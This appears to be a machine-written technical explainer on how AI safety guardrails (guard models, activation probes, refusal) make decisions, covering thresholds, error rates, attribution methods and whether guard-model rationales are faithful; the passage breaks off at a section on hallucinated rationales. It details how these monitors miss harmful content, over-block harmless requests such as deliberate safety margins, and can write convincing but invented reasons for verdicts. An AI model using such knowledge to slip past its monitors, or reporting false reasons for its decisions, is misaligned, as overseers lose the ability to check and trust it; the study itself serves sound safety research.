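# Explaining why AI safety guardrails succeed or fail

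## What is a guardrail, and what would explain one of its decisions?

AI safety guardrails are mechanisms meant to stop an AI system from giving harmful help. The companies behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini use them to withhold help with, for example, biological weapons or attacks on computer networks, while leaving ordinary requests alone. Guardrails let some harmful requests through and turn away some people who wanted nothing harmful. Most guardrails are neural networks that learned from labelled examples, so their errors can't be traced to a particular line of code. Researchers who work on explaining guardrails try to find out what a decision depended on and whether the designers would have wanted it to depend on that.

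There are three main kinds of guardrail. A guard model is a separate model that labels a prompt or a response as safe or unsafe. A probe is a much smaller classifier, usually a linear one, that works on the numbers a chat model computes internally as it processes a conversation. Refusal is the chat model's trained behaviour of declining a request. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of defences against attempts to get around a model's safety training, uses "guardrail" more narrowly to mean only external mechanisms that leave the chat model unchanged, which excludes refusal. The wider sense is more useful for explanation, because all three kinds act on the same requests and researchers study them with much the same tools.

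Guard models differ in what they take as input. Some products put one on each side of the chat model. According to *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, which Artificial Analysis produced in partnership with NVIDIA (whose own guard models were among those compared), an input guard can stop a bad prompt before the main model runs, and an output guard can catch a harmful answer to an innocent-looking question. Some answers look harmless unless they are read with the question, so *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, gave a single guard model both sides of the exchange. When people tried to break the system, serious failures fell from about 19 to about 9 per million attempts, although the second figure rests on only two failures.

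### One request, three guardrails

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a system that has all three kinds. Suppose a student asks GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship model of that family, how a respiratory virus gets into lung cells. The model has learned to decline dangerous biology requests, but in OpenAI's tests it refused only about 1% of harmless biology prompts, so it will almost certainly begin an answer. While it writes, probes, which OpenAI calls activation classifiers, monitor its internal numbers. If they indicate that the model may be about to produce harmful content, the system pauses the text on the student's screen until a separate check has determined whether the content is harmful.

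Meanwhile, a fast topical classifier checks only whether the messages relate to the areas OpenAI safeguards. It will probably flag a question about a virus, and the conversation then goes to a guard model that OpenAI calls a safety reasoner. This model determines which category in a written taxonomy of threats the answer belongs to, if any, and blocks the answer if that category is high-risk. An explanation of how a virus enters a cell is textbook material, so it goes through. Help with troubleshooting an experiment on the same virus might be blocked, because OpenAI restricts that kind of assistance for ordinary users.

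OpenAI combines the layers because each one lets some unsafe content through. Without the classifiers, Sol gave an unsafe answer to about 6% of the severe biology prompts in the same tests.

### Inside a transformer

Nearly all chat models and guard models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a long list of numbers. It then passes these lists through a series of layers, each containing attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention heads carry information from one token's list to another's, so the list for "it" can pick up information about the noun that "it" refers to. The MLP is a set of simple units called neurons that work on one token at a time. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the token's numbers and, depending on the result, adds its own pattern to the list. The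 list for one token at one layer is called an activation. After the final layer, the model converts the last token's activation into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

Researchers often treat an activation as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A direction in that space is a particular mixture of the activation's numbers, and a linear probe measures how far an activation lies along one direction. This takes little extra computation because the chat model has already computed the activations. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of a mid-sized model needs a few hundred thousand arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate guard model.

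### Scores, thresholds and errors

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, set out the arithmetic for probes that Google DeepMind built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The simplest one multiplies each number in an activation by a learned weight, adds up the products, averages the result over all tokens in the prompt and adds a constant. A squashing function σ turns that raw score s into a number between 0 and 1, and the system compares it with a threshold τ:

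block if σ(s) > τ, otherwise allow

A raw score of 2 becomes 0.88. The system blocks the request if the threshold is 0.8 but lets it pass if the threshold is 0.9. So the threshold somebody chose is part of the explanation for any such verdict.

How a probe combines tokens also matters. Averaging across tokens dilutes one harmful sentence in a very long prompt, so Kramár and colleagues also built probes that keep only the highest-scoring tokens. To explain such a probe's decision, we can point to a few tokens, although attention has already mixed information from earlier words into them.

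Guard models that answer in words also have a score: the probability they give to a word such as "unsafe". Refusal has no comparable score visible from outside the model. Experiments have to test whether there is one inside it, in the form of a refusal direction along which refused and answered requests differ.

Companies often chain a guardrail that uses little compute to one that uses more. Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds: requests that score below the lower one pass, those above the upper one count as attacks, and a full language model classifies the rest. In their tests, the language model classified about 8% of cases, and the combination had a lower error rate than either part alone, though the error bars were wide. Cunningham and colleagues run a probe on all traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and send about 5.5% of it to a guard model. They then blend the two raw scores, weighting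 the probe 55% and the guard model 45%. A block from that system depends on both networks, so an explanation needs to cover both.

Over-blocking means flagging or refusing a harmless request, a false positive. A miss means letting harmful content through, a false negative. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, a benchmark for guard models, define the two rates in the usual way:

false-positive rate = harmless items flagged ÷ all harmless items

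false-negative rate = harmful items missed ÷ all harmful items

Recall is the share of harmful items that the guardrail catches, which is one minus the false-negative rate. Precision is the share of flagged items that really are harmful. Lowering the threshold tends to raise recall and the false-positive rate together. Precision also depends on how common harmful requests are, and in live traffic they are rare. Take a million requests of which 1 in 10,000 is harmful, and a guardrail with 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate:

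| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

About 99% of this guardrail's flags are wrong, even though it catches nearly everything it should. A benchmark can easily hide this problem. XSTest, a test set Artificial Analysis used, contains 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones. With the same error rates, the guardrail would flag 190 of the unsafe prompts and two or three of the safe ones, so its precision would be about 99%.

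The rarity in the example is plausible. OpenAI forecast that about 8.6 in every 100,000 conversation turns with GPT-5.6 Sol would break its harassment policy. This gives a sense of scale, although it is the rate of bad outputs in one category, not the share of requests that are harmful.

Published rates need careful reading for the same reason. In a month-long trial on live traffic, Cunningham and colleagues' system flagged 0.05% of all queries. Anthropic's summary for a wider audience, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, reports the same number as a refusal rate on harmless queries. The two rates can be close when harmful queries are rare, but neither gives the precision. At 0.05%, a million queries produce 500 flags. If 100 of those queries were harmful, at least 400 of the flags fell on harmless ones.

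Recall in live traffic is even harder to measure, because nobody knows how many harmful requests went unflagged. Companies estimate it on test sets they assemble themselves. On one made deliberately difficult, OpenAI's monitors for GPT-5.6 caught 94.8% of the biology cases and 80.6% of the cybersecurity cases.

Some over-blocking is deliberate. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with a wide "safety margin". Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the classifiers block requests that are probably benign but have a small chance of being harmful, so that fewer harmful ones get through. At first, Anthropic blocked almost all biology requests. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company then rewrote the rules for what the classifier should catch and retrained it on new data, which cut the number of biology requests diverted to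 a less capable model by about 85%.

Both of those announcements count requests caught in the margin as false positives, but when Anthropic writes about the later Fable 5.1, it reserves the term for uses that it did not intend the classifier to block. This difference matters when explaining a decision, because a guardrail that blocks a request inside the margin is working as designed.

### What "why did it fire?" can mean

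OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), about a more capable successor to GPT-5.6, warns users that the model's safeguards may interrupt legitimate work, including work that does not appear directly related to cybersecurity. A user whose task stops for no visible reason will ask why, and so will the engineers who have to fix it, but they may be asking different questions.

An explanation can identify which parts of the input led to the decision. For example, the word "exploit" in a file name might have raised the guardrail's score more than anything else in the conversation, and the request might have passed without it. An attribution is a score for how much each part of the input contributed.

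An explanation can also identify which layers, attention heads or neurons turned the input into a decision. An engineer who knows this may be able to predict which other inputs will activate the same parts, including inputs nobody has thought to test.

An explanation can also be about the policy, the written rules that say what the guardrail should block and allow. It then has to show whether the verdict follows from those rules, which details about words and neurons can't establish without the rules themselves. In July, the classifier could well have blocked a patient's request for Fable 5 to interpret a lab result, and the block would have fit the broad boundary Anthropic had chosen. After the August update, the same block would count as a mistake, even if the same words had triggered it.

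A verdict can match the policy for a bad reason, too. A guard model that reacts to the word "bomb" will correctly block many requests for bomb-making instructions, but it will also block a history student's question about bombs. Checking verdicts one at a time may never reveal this. That is part of the appeal of a certificate, a mathematical proof that a classifier behaves correctly on every case in a specified set.

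### Reading a signal and changing it

Much of the evidence about what happens inside a model is correlational. A researcher trains a probe on activations, finds that it separates harmful requests from harmless ones, and concludes that the activations carry information about harm. This limited conclusion is sound. Cunningham and colleagues' probe on Claude Sonnet 4 did almost as well against a collection of attacks as a guard model built from Claude Haiku 4.5, so the activations clearly carry that information. The probe's scores also agreed less with those of a separate guard model than two guard models' scores agreed with each other, which suggests that the probe uses somewhat different information.

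Anthropic's summary likens what the probe picks up to Claude's "gut intuitions". The comparison may be apt, but the probe's accuracy can't establish it. Training makes a probe use whatever correlates with the label, and technical vocabulary correlates with dangerous chemistry, so an accurate probe may be detecting the vocabulary. Its accuracy also doesn't show that Claude uses the information when it answers or refuses. If the probe is the guardrail, its decision is computed from the activations, but we don't yet know whether the chat model's behaviour depends on the same information.

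Researchers can get causal evidence by changing something and checking whether the verdict changes. In activation patching, a researcher runs a model on two inputs, such as a harmful request and a harmless one with nearly the same wording, and copies an activation from one run into the other. If copying the output of a single attention head into the harmless run flips the verdict to "unsafe", that head carries information the verdict depends on. If copying a head's output makes no difference, that head is less likely to matter.

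Ablation removes a part instead. The researcher sets a neuron's output to zero or to its average value, or subtracts an activation's component along one direction, and sees what changes. If removing one direction stops a chat model from refusing but otherwise leaves its behavior normal, that direction was necessary for its refusals. Patching a part into another run tests whether that part is sufficient to produce the verdict.

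Both methods need a candidate to test, and single neurons are often poor ones because one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is an additional network trained to rebuild each activation accurately as a sum of as few features as possible from a large dictionary. These features are often easier to interpret than neurons. For example, one might be active on text about explosives and another on polite requests. Researchers usually name a feature after the texts that activate it most strongly, so the name is a guess from correlation until somebody removes or strengthens the feature and checks the effect.

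Explanations in words have the same gap. An explanation is plausible if a reader finds it convincing, and faithful if it reflects what caused the decision. Wu and colleagues tested 18 guard models on both their labels and the passages they quoted as evidence. YuFeng-XGuard-8B, the best at quoting, scored 88% for its labels on prompts (by F1, a measure that combines precision and recall) and under 12% for its passages.

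That dismal score measures plausibility, or how well the quoted passages agree with what an annotator would cite. The reference passages came from three language models, and from human annotators where the models produced nothing verifiable. A guard model could quote the expected passage when its verdict depended on something else, or base its verdict on the right passage but quote it badly. The same doubt applies to rationales, the reasons that some guard models write alongside a verdict. To test for faithfulness, someone has to alter the passage and run the guard model again.

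## Which words in a request triggered the verdict?

The most direct way to find out whether a word mattered is to delete it and run the guard model again. Take an invented example: a guard model gives the question "how do I kill a Python process" an unsafe score of 0.81, and the score falls to 0.22 without "kill". Deletion assigns the word the difference:

attribution of "kill" = 0.81 − 0.22 = 0.59

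Doing this for every word takes eight runs, one for the full question and one for each of its seven words. If the threshold is 0.5, the guard model would have let the question through without "kill", so an engineer who gets a complaint from a programmer can start with that word.

Deleting words doesn't show whether the guard model reacts to "kill" anywhere or only after "how do I", or why "Python process" didn't lower the score. It can also miss words that matter. If either of two phrases in a request is enough to get it flagged, deleting only one changes nothing, so both get an importance score near zero.

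The same method works on a chat model's refusals if we replace the guard model's score with the probability of a refusal. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) masks one token of the prompt at a time and measures how much the log-probability of a fixed refusal changes. The models it tests write out reasoning before they answer, and the method keeps that reasoning unchanged. The score therefore measures only a word's direct effect on the refusal, and is too low for a word that mostly shaped the reasoning. The score is also the absolute value of the change, so it doesn't show whether the word made a refusal more or less likely.

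### Deletion makes strange sentences

Deleting "kill" leaves "how do I a Python process", and a guard model has probably seen few sentences like that in training, so some of the fall to 0.22 might come from the broken grammar. Deleting "process" leaves "how do I kill a Python", which is a question about a snake, so the deletion score would measure the difference between two unrelated questions.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of attribution methods, lists unnatural inputs of this kind among the common causes of failure. One remedy is to replace the word with a placeholder, but the placeholder may also be unfamiliar to the model. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) mostly got better results with the token for unknown words than with the mask token. They suspect this is because the mask token never appeared during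 their classifiers' fine-tuning. Another remedy is to swap in an ordinary word, such as "stop" for "kill". The sentence stays natural, but the score then measures the effect of "kill" relative to "stop", and a different substitute could give a different result.

### Gradients

Deleting each word in turn means running the network once per word, which gets slow for long conversations. A gradient scores every word with one forward and one backward pass through the network.

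Each token enters a transformer as a list of numbers called an embedding. The gradient measures how fast the unsafe score would change if someone shifted those numbers very slightly. To get a single score per token, researchers can take the length of the gradient, which drops the sign, or multiply the gradient by the embedding:

gradient × input = xᵢ · ∂s/∂xᵢ

Here xᵢ is the embedding of token i, s is the guard model's score, and the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding up the products. (Attribution patching uses a similar approximation for a model's internal parts.)

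A gradient only describes tiny changes, though. Once a guard model is nearly certain, a small shift in any one word may leave the score flat, so even a decisive word can have a gradient close to zero. Integrated gradients get around this by starting from a baseline b, an input that is supposed to contain no information, and moving to the real input in m steps. The method averages the gradients along the way:

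IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · (1/m) Σₖ ∂s/∂xᵢ, measured at b + (k/m)(x − b) for k = 1, …, m

With enough steps, the attributions add up to s(x) − s(b). In the invented example, if the baseline scored 0.05, the attributions for the seven words would add up to 0.76.

The baseline has to be chosen, and common choices are a list of zeros, the average embedding, and mask or padding tokens. The score for "kill" is measured relative to whatever replaces it, so a different baseline can change how the words rank. The points along the path are unnatural inputs, because an embedding halfway between "kill" and a list of zeros doesn't correspond to any word.

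Using gradients to explain a refusal requires a number that represents refusing. *First Token Matters* (2026) takes the raw score a chat model gives to "Sorry" as its first word and subtracts the score for "Okay". On a request for bomb-making instructions, the word "bomb" received much less attribution in a model trained to reason at length than in an ordinary chat model. Across a benchmark of harmful requests, however, the first harmful word ranked higher by attribution in the reasoning models than in the chat models. A word can rank high and still receive a small share of the total attribution, so a single highlighted sentence can mislead readers about how a model treats harmful words in general.

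### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory and deal with words that depend on each other. The method adds a word to every possible combination of the other words and averages the changes in the score:

φᵢ = Σ over S of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S plus word i) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of words, S is a set of words that doesn't contain word i, |S| is its size, and v(S) is the score when only the words in S are present. The fraction gives equal weight to every order of adding the words.

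To keep the arithmetic short, treat "Python process" as one unit and leave "how do I … a" in place. All four scores are invented:

| Text | Score |
|---|---|
| how do I a | 0.10 |
| how do I kill a | 0.90 |
| how do I a Python process | 0.22 |
| how do I kill a Python process | 0.81 |

Adding "kill" raises the score by 0.80 when "Python process" is absent and by 0.59 when it is present, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.695. Adding "Python process" raises the score by 0.12 when "kill" is absent and lowers it by 0.09 when "kill" is present, which averages to 0.015. The two values sum to 0.71, the full rise in the score from 0.10 to 0.81.

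The four scores show that "Python process" lowered the guard model's score for "kill", but by far too little to prevent the false positive. This is probably the most useful fact in the table for someone trying to fix the error, but averaging hides it, so a chart of the averaged values would show "Python process" as almost irrelevant.

The amount of computation is also a problem. Seven separate words have 2⁷ = 128 combinations to score, and thirty words have more than a billion. SHAP, the usual software for this, approximates the values from a limited number of masked inputs. LIME, a related method, deletes random sets of words and fits a simple linear model to the resulting scores.

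"Absent" also needs a definition. We can fill the gaps with reference words or average over natural sentences that contain the words in S. Sarpong and Commey explain that these definitions agree only when the features are independent of each other. Words in a sentence are not independent, so two people can compute exact Shapley values for the same verdict and get different numbers if they choose different definitions.

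### Testing whether the cited words matter

One way to grade these methods is to compare their output with the words a person would pick. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (Yuan, Nie and colleagues, 2025) did this for refusals by Llama-3.1-8B, a chat model from Meta, using prompts in which the likely trigger words were already marked. SHAP matched the marked words with an accuracy of 0.82, integrated gradients with 0.76 and deletion with 0.71. This comparison measures plausibility, so a method that correctly found some other reason for a refusal would score lower.

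There are two standard tests of faithfulness. Let E be the words that an explanation cites:

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without E)

sufficiency = s(x) − s(E alone)

If an explanation is faithful, removing the words it cites should lower the score substantially (high comprehensiveness), and keeping only those words should barely change it (a small sufficiency gap). In the invented example, citing "kill" gives a comprehensiveness of 0.59. If "kill" alone scored 0.78, the sufficiency gap would be 0.03. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) applies both tests to several attribution methods on six language models, though with only seven prompts.

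An explanation can pass both tests trivially by citing the entire prompt, so the number of cited words needs a limit. Both tests also feed the guard model fragments, which raises the usual problems with unnatural inputs. It helps to delete the same number of random words as a control and measure how much of the effect remains.

Subramanian, Islam and Khan (2026), in *Beyond Unsafe Detection*, ran this control. They built MTAG-Probe, a separate model that points to the user's words that led to an unsafe answer over several turns of conversation. To make its training labels, they replaced passages with neutral text, replayed the conversations and recorded which replacements made the answers safer. They then tried its choices on two guard models it had not been trained with, deleting at most 15% of the user's words. The table shows how often an "unsafe" verdict flipped to "safe":

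| Words deleted | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|
| MTAG-Probe's choice | 50.6% | 28.7% |
| Random words | 17.7% | 15.2% |
| Words from a list of risky vocabulary | 7.2% | 7.0% |

MTAG-Probe clearly finds words that affect Llama Guard's verdicts. The evidence is weaker for ShieldGemma, since deleting random words had over half the effect of deleting the words MTAG-Probe picked. The bottom row shows that the guard models' verdicts depended less on alarming words than on random ones, even though a person skimming the conversation would probably highlight the alarming words. This may be because the harm in these conversations builds up over several turns.

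The exact words may matter less than the turn they come from. In a test on MTAG-Probe's own verdicts, deleting the words it selected flipped 48.4% of the verdicts, while deleting random words from the turns it selected flipped 44.0%. An auditor could therefore trust it more to find the right turn than to find the right words within that turn.

### Guard models built to cite evidence

The guard models that Wu and colleagues tested were poor at quoting the passages annotators expected. Two newer guard models learned to quote such passages during training.

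*A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (Islam and Surdeanu, 2026) introduced LEG, which labels a prompt and highlights words in it. A small transformer reads the prompt, and two classifiers use its activations, one to label the whole prompt and the other to label each word. The largest version has 304 million parameters, compared with 7 or 8 billion for many guard models. Islam and Surdeanu trained separate versions on the labelled prompts in AEGIS2.0, WildGuardMix and ToxicChat.

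These collections had no word labels, so Islam and Surdeanu used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to supply them. They asked it why each prompt was considered safe and, separately, why it was considered unsafe, so one question always had a false premise. If GPT-4o-mini gave the correct label both times, they kept the words that appeared in both answers. For a request to hack into an account and steal personal data, these were "hack" and "steal personal data". This produced word labels for about two thirds of the prompts in AEGIS2.0 and WildGuardMix and 86% of those in ToxicChat. When one person labelled 50 prompts from each collection, agreement with GPT-4o-mini was only moderate (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was between 0.44 and 0.55), mostly because the person and the model marked phrases of different lengths.

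*A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) introduces ARBITER, a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to write the best case that a prompt is harmless and the best case that it is harmful, each in at most 24 tokens. It then compares them in at most 40 tokens, picks the stronger one, and gives a verdict with the phrases that support it. The original Llama model wrote the example arguments for training, while the phrase labels came from LEG's dataset, and so ultimately from GPT-4o-mini. Because it writes all this text, ARBITER takes about 0.66 seconds per prompt, compared with about 0.015 seconds for the largest LEG.

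The table gives results for versions trained and tested on the same collection. "Cited words F1" measures agreement with GPT-4o-mini's labels.

| | AEGIS2.0 | WildGuardMix | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEG (largest), detection F1 | 87.5 | 87.7 | 78.6 |
| LEG, detection F1 with top three cited words masked | 37.8 | 77.7 | 56.8 |
| LEG, cited words F1 | 79.6 | 75.8 | 66.0 |
| ARBITER, detection F1 | 87.2 | 89.1 | 82.3 |
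| ARBITER, comprehensiveness with all cited phrases deleted | 0.81 | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| ARBITER, cited words F1 | 76.4 | 78.1 | 66.7 |

LEG and ARBITER both detect unsafe prompts about as well as much larger or more expensive guard models. Their detection F1 was lower on collections they had not trained on, ranging from 62 to 82 for the largest LEG and from 68 to 84 for ARBITER.

The faithfulness results are more mixed than the two papers suggest. On AEGIS2.0, masking LEG's top three words severely reduces its detection of unsafe prompts, so its verdicts do depend on the words it highlights. LEG's design doesn't guarantee this, because the classifier that judges the prompt never receives the highlights. On WildGuardMix, however, LEG still detects most unsafe prompts without its top three words. ARBITER was 99% sure on average of the WildGuardMix prompts it correctly called unsafe, and its average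 was still 56% after every phrase it cited was deleted. The remaining text in those prompts was enough to support many of the verdicts.

ARBITER also shows that more plausible explanations can be less faithful. On the WildGuardMix test prompts, the version trained on WildGuardMix agreed best with the word labels (78.1) but had the lowest comprehensiveness (0.44). The version trained on ToxicChat agreed worst (62.7) but had higher comprehensiveness (0.58). This comparison is rough because the two versions didn't catch exactly the same prompts.

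Neither paper includes a sufficiency test or a control with random words. Some of the falls in the table probably come from damage to the text, since Subramanian and colleagues found that random deletion flipped 17.7% of Llama Guard's verdicts. The tests also cover only the cited phrases, not ARBITER's written arguments. When two annotators checked 200 of ARBITER's outputs, the written comparison did not match the final label in about 15% of them, which is a reason to be careful with free-text rationales too.

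Training on word labels made the largest LEG less likely to flag the harmless prompts in XSTest, many of which resemble the question about Python. Islam and Surdeanu use nearly the same question to illustrate this type of prompt. When trained on WildGuardMix, the largest LEG flagged 1.6% of the harmless prompts with word labels and 6.4% without them. When trained on AEGIS2.0, it flagged 22% and 33.6%. For the middle-sized LEG, with 86 million parameters, word labels made no difference or slightly increased the rate on those two collections. The choice of training data affected the results much more than word labels did.

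### Methods disagree about planted shortcuts

Islam and Surdeanu also compared LEG's highlights with those from LIME and SHAP. On AEGIS2.0, the best SHAP result was an F1 of 46, far below LEG's 80. But the scores measured agreement with GPT-4o-mini's word labels, which were used to train LEG but not SHAP. SHAP was explaining a different classifier, and its highlighted words could have been the ones that classifier used.

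A fair comparison of attribution methods needs a model whose reasons are already known. Bastings and colleagues, at Google Research, made such models by inserting artificial tokens that determined the label into film reviews and into Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. Classifiers trained on the altered data scored almost 100% on a test where only the planted tokens indicated the label. Classifiers trained on the original data scored 50%, the same as guessing. The first group therefore had to be using the planted tokens, and a faithful attribution method should rank those tokens highest.

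The tests used BERT, an early transformer, and an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text in order. For the toxicity data, the table shows what share of the top-ranked tokens were planted. In the columns for pairs, a planted token determined the label only if a second planted token was also present.

| Method | BERT, single | BERT, pair | LSTM, single | LSTM, pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of gradient | 99% | 99% | 37% | 54% |
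| Gradient × input | 41% | 43% | 100% | 68% |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 41% | 43% | 100% | 95% |
| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 100% | 59% | 100% | 85% |

The simplest method works best on BERT but worst on the LSTM. LIME finds every shortcut that consists of one token, but does poorly on BERT when the shortcut is a combination of two tokens. The choice of baseline also affects the results. For BERT on short film reviews, integrated gradients found 29% of the single planted tokens with zeros as the baseline, 71% with mask tokens and 79% with padding. On longer reviews, the share found fell to 28% with padding and rose to 99% with mask tokens.

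*Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) criticises tests with synthetic tokens for covering only extreme shortcuts. BERT and LSTMs are also old, but attribution methods still disagree on newer language models. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) used LIME and a form of integrated gradients to rank the same sets of explanations for 10,880 commonsense questions. The two methods chose the same top explanation only about 20% of the time. According to Sarpong and Commey, some disagreement is unavoidable because, mathematically, no attribution method can have every property people would reasonably want.

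This makes it risky to choose an attribution method for a guard model by reputation. LEG's network is a close relative of BERT, but Islam and Surdeanu didn't compare LEG with the length of the gradient, which did so well on BERT. A team that wants to explain its own guard model could plant a shortcut in a copy of it and see which method finds the shortcut. However, a method that finds a single odd token may still miss a subtler cue, such as a style of phrasing.

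## Do the reasons a guard model writes down explain its decision?

Many recent guard models, which researchers call reasoning guards, write a rationale along with each verdict because sentences can explain things that highlighted words can't, such as that a request is harmless because the policy has an exception for it, or that two innocent halves of a request add up to something dangerous. However, a guard model can learn to write convincing reasons without using them to decide, even though the rationale reads like an account of its decision.

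### How guard models learn to give reasons

Most datasets for training guard models contain requests and labels but no reasons. Developers usually get the reasons from a larger language model, the teacher, and train the guard model to reproduce the teacher's text along with the label.

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *YuFeng-XGuard*, describe how they trained a guard model at Alibaba to explain its verdicts. One model gave each example a risk category and wrote a rationale, and a more capable model checked both and threw out poor ones. This produced 2.8 million training examples. The finished guard model gives its verdict in its first token and continues with an explanation only if the operator wants one. The explanation can't have influenced the verdict, because a transformer writes from left to right. Lin and colleagues argue that training on both together still guides the model towards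 verdicts it can justify, which may be true of the model in general.

Other reasoning guards, including GuardReasoner and ARBITER, write their reasons first, so the reasons can affect the verdict. Lin and colleagues tested whether this order helps, using versions of their model trained on 2 million examples. Explaining first lowered F1 in all eight groups of benchmarks, by up to 2.3 points, possibly because the model had learned to give its verdict first. After they added reinforcement learning that rewarded the right verdict and the right risk category, explaining first did better in six of the eight groups. So a guard model can learn to use its own reasons, but it doesn't do so automatically. The reward didn't depend on whether the reasons were true. Lin and colleagues left reinforcement learning out of the released model because it hardly improved instant verdicts.

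A teacher that already knows the answer creates another problem. Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *ConsisGuard*, describe giving their teacher, DeepSeek-R1, the policy, the request and the correct label:

rationale = teacher(policy, request, correct label)

The paper's equation and caption both include the label, although the printed prompt template has no place for it. This teacher only has to find reasons for the label it is given, not work out whether the request is harmful. If an annotator wrongly labelled "how do I kill a Python process" as unsafe, the teacher could write that stopping processes can disrupt other people's computers, which sounds reasonable but has nothing to do with the annotator's mistake.

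A guard model trained on such text can learn to predict the label from whatever cues work, and separately learn to write policy-like prose that fits the label. Ordinary training on the teacher's text doesn't force the model's label predictions to depend on its ability to write that prose. That would fit Wu and colleagues' finding that YuFeng-XGuard-8B was far better at labelling prompts than at quoting the evidence for its labels.

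### From policy to rationale to verdict

A guard model's rationale sometimes contradicts its verdict. The model may describe a serious risk and then answer "safe", which Wang, Chu and colleagues call under-enforcement and which can cause a miss. It may also describe a harmless request and then answer "unsafe", which they call over-enforcement and which can cause over-blocking.

Wang, Chu and colleagues treat a decision as a chain that runs from the policy to the rationale to the verdict, and they score each link from 1 to 10. Policy grounding measures whether the rationale identifies the relevant risk and applies the right rule to the request. Decision entailment measures whether the verdict follows from the rationale. The overall score is a weighted average:

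S = λ · grounding + (1 − λ) · entailment

With λ at 0.5, a rationale that applies the policy perfectly (10) but ends in the opposite verdict (1) scores 5.5. A mediocre rationale with a loosely connected verdict could also score 5.5. Because the average can hide the contradiction it is meant to detect, Wang, Chu and colleagues also count a gap whenever the entailment score alone falls below a threshold.

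They trained their own guard model, ConsisGuard, in two stages. In the first, they kept only the teacher's rationales with a high S and trained Qwen2.5, a chat model from Alibaba, to reproduce them.

The second stage works on attention heads. Wang, Chu and colleagues used causal tracing, a relative of activation patching, to find the heads that matter most for writing the rationale and the heads that matter most for the verdict. They added up each group's average outputs to get two vectors, v_R for the rationale and v_Y for the verdict. Examples with a high S supplied the target vectors, v_R* and v_Y*, and training then penalised

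‖v_R − v_R*‖² + ‖v_Y − v_Y*‖² + η‖(v_Y − v_R) − (v_Y* − v_R*)‖²

The first two terms pull each vector towards its target. The third, weighted by η, adds a penalty when the vectors miss their targets in different directions, because that changes the relation between them. Wang, Chu and colleagues call this relation coupling. In their data, examples with a lower S had a larger coupling discrepancy and a lower detection F1. Training on the selected heads gave a higher F1 than training on random heads or on the last layer.

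That comparison is good evidence that the selected heads are useful for training, but weaker evidence that the verdict depends on the rationale. The vectors are averages, and a vector can be close to its target even if the rationale has no effect on the verdict. The paper doesn't report a more direct test, which would be to change the rationale, keep the request the same and see whether the verdict changes.

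The table compares the untrained chat models with ConsisGuard:

| Model and task | S before | S after | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters, prompts | 7.45 | 8.86 | 56.9 | 81.0 |
| 3 billion parameters, responses | 7.51 | 8.93 | 66.9 | 81.1 |
| 7 billion parameters, prompts | 8.02 | 9.39 | 69.9 | 81.6 |
| 7 billion parameters, responses | 8.42 | 9.41 | 68.1 | 81.7 |

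A chart in the paper shows under-enforcement and over-enforcement both falling, but the text gives no rates, so it's hard to say how many verdicts contradicted their rationales. The change in S is also uncertain. Another of the paper's tables lists the larger untrained model at 8.39 on prompts, not 8.02, and ConsisGuard at 9.36, which makes the gain 0.97 points instead of 1.37.

A language model assigned all these scores, and Wang, Chu and colleagues acknowledge that it may be biased and that the method needs more checking by people. They also used the same kind of score to choose the training examples, so ConsisGuard learned from text selected to score well with this kind of judge. S measures whether a rationale and a verdict fit together, which is not the same as faithfulness. For example, the judge is instructed to deduct three points if a guard model marks a request as harmful because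 of a single neutral word. A guard model whose verdict really did come from one such word would lose points for a rationale that reported this, and could regain them with a more convincing but invented reason.

A higher S doesn't guarantee better detection, either. Wang, Chu and colleagues replaced their second stage with DPO, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. This gave a higher S on prompts than ConsisGuard (9.65 against 9.36) but a lower F1 (80.7 against 81.6).

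ConsisGuard's gains over other guard models are small. The larger version had an average F1 of 81.58 on five prompt benchmarks, against 80.82 for GuardReasoner-8B, and 81.65 on five response benchmarks, against 81.22. The advantage disappeared when Wang, Chu and colleagues applied their method to Llama-3.1-8B instead of Qwen. That version averaged 80.59 on the prompt benchmarks and 80.86 on the response benchmarks, both slightly below GuardReasoner-8B.

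### Rationales that get the facts wrong

A rationale can fit its verdict perfectly and still be false. This is easiest to check when the guard model is judging an image, because anyone can compare the rationale with the image. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (*When Safety Rationales Hallucinate*, 2026) tested guard models on four collections of memes, about COVID-19, US politics, women and LGBTQ+ Pride. They combined five vision-language models with up to nine ways of producing a rationale, some of which let the model crop or zoom into the image before deciding.

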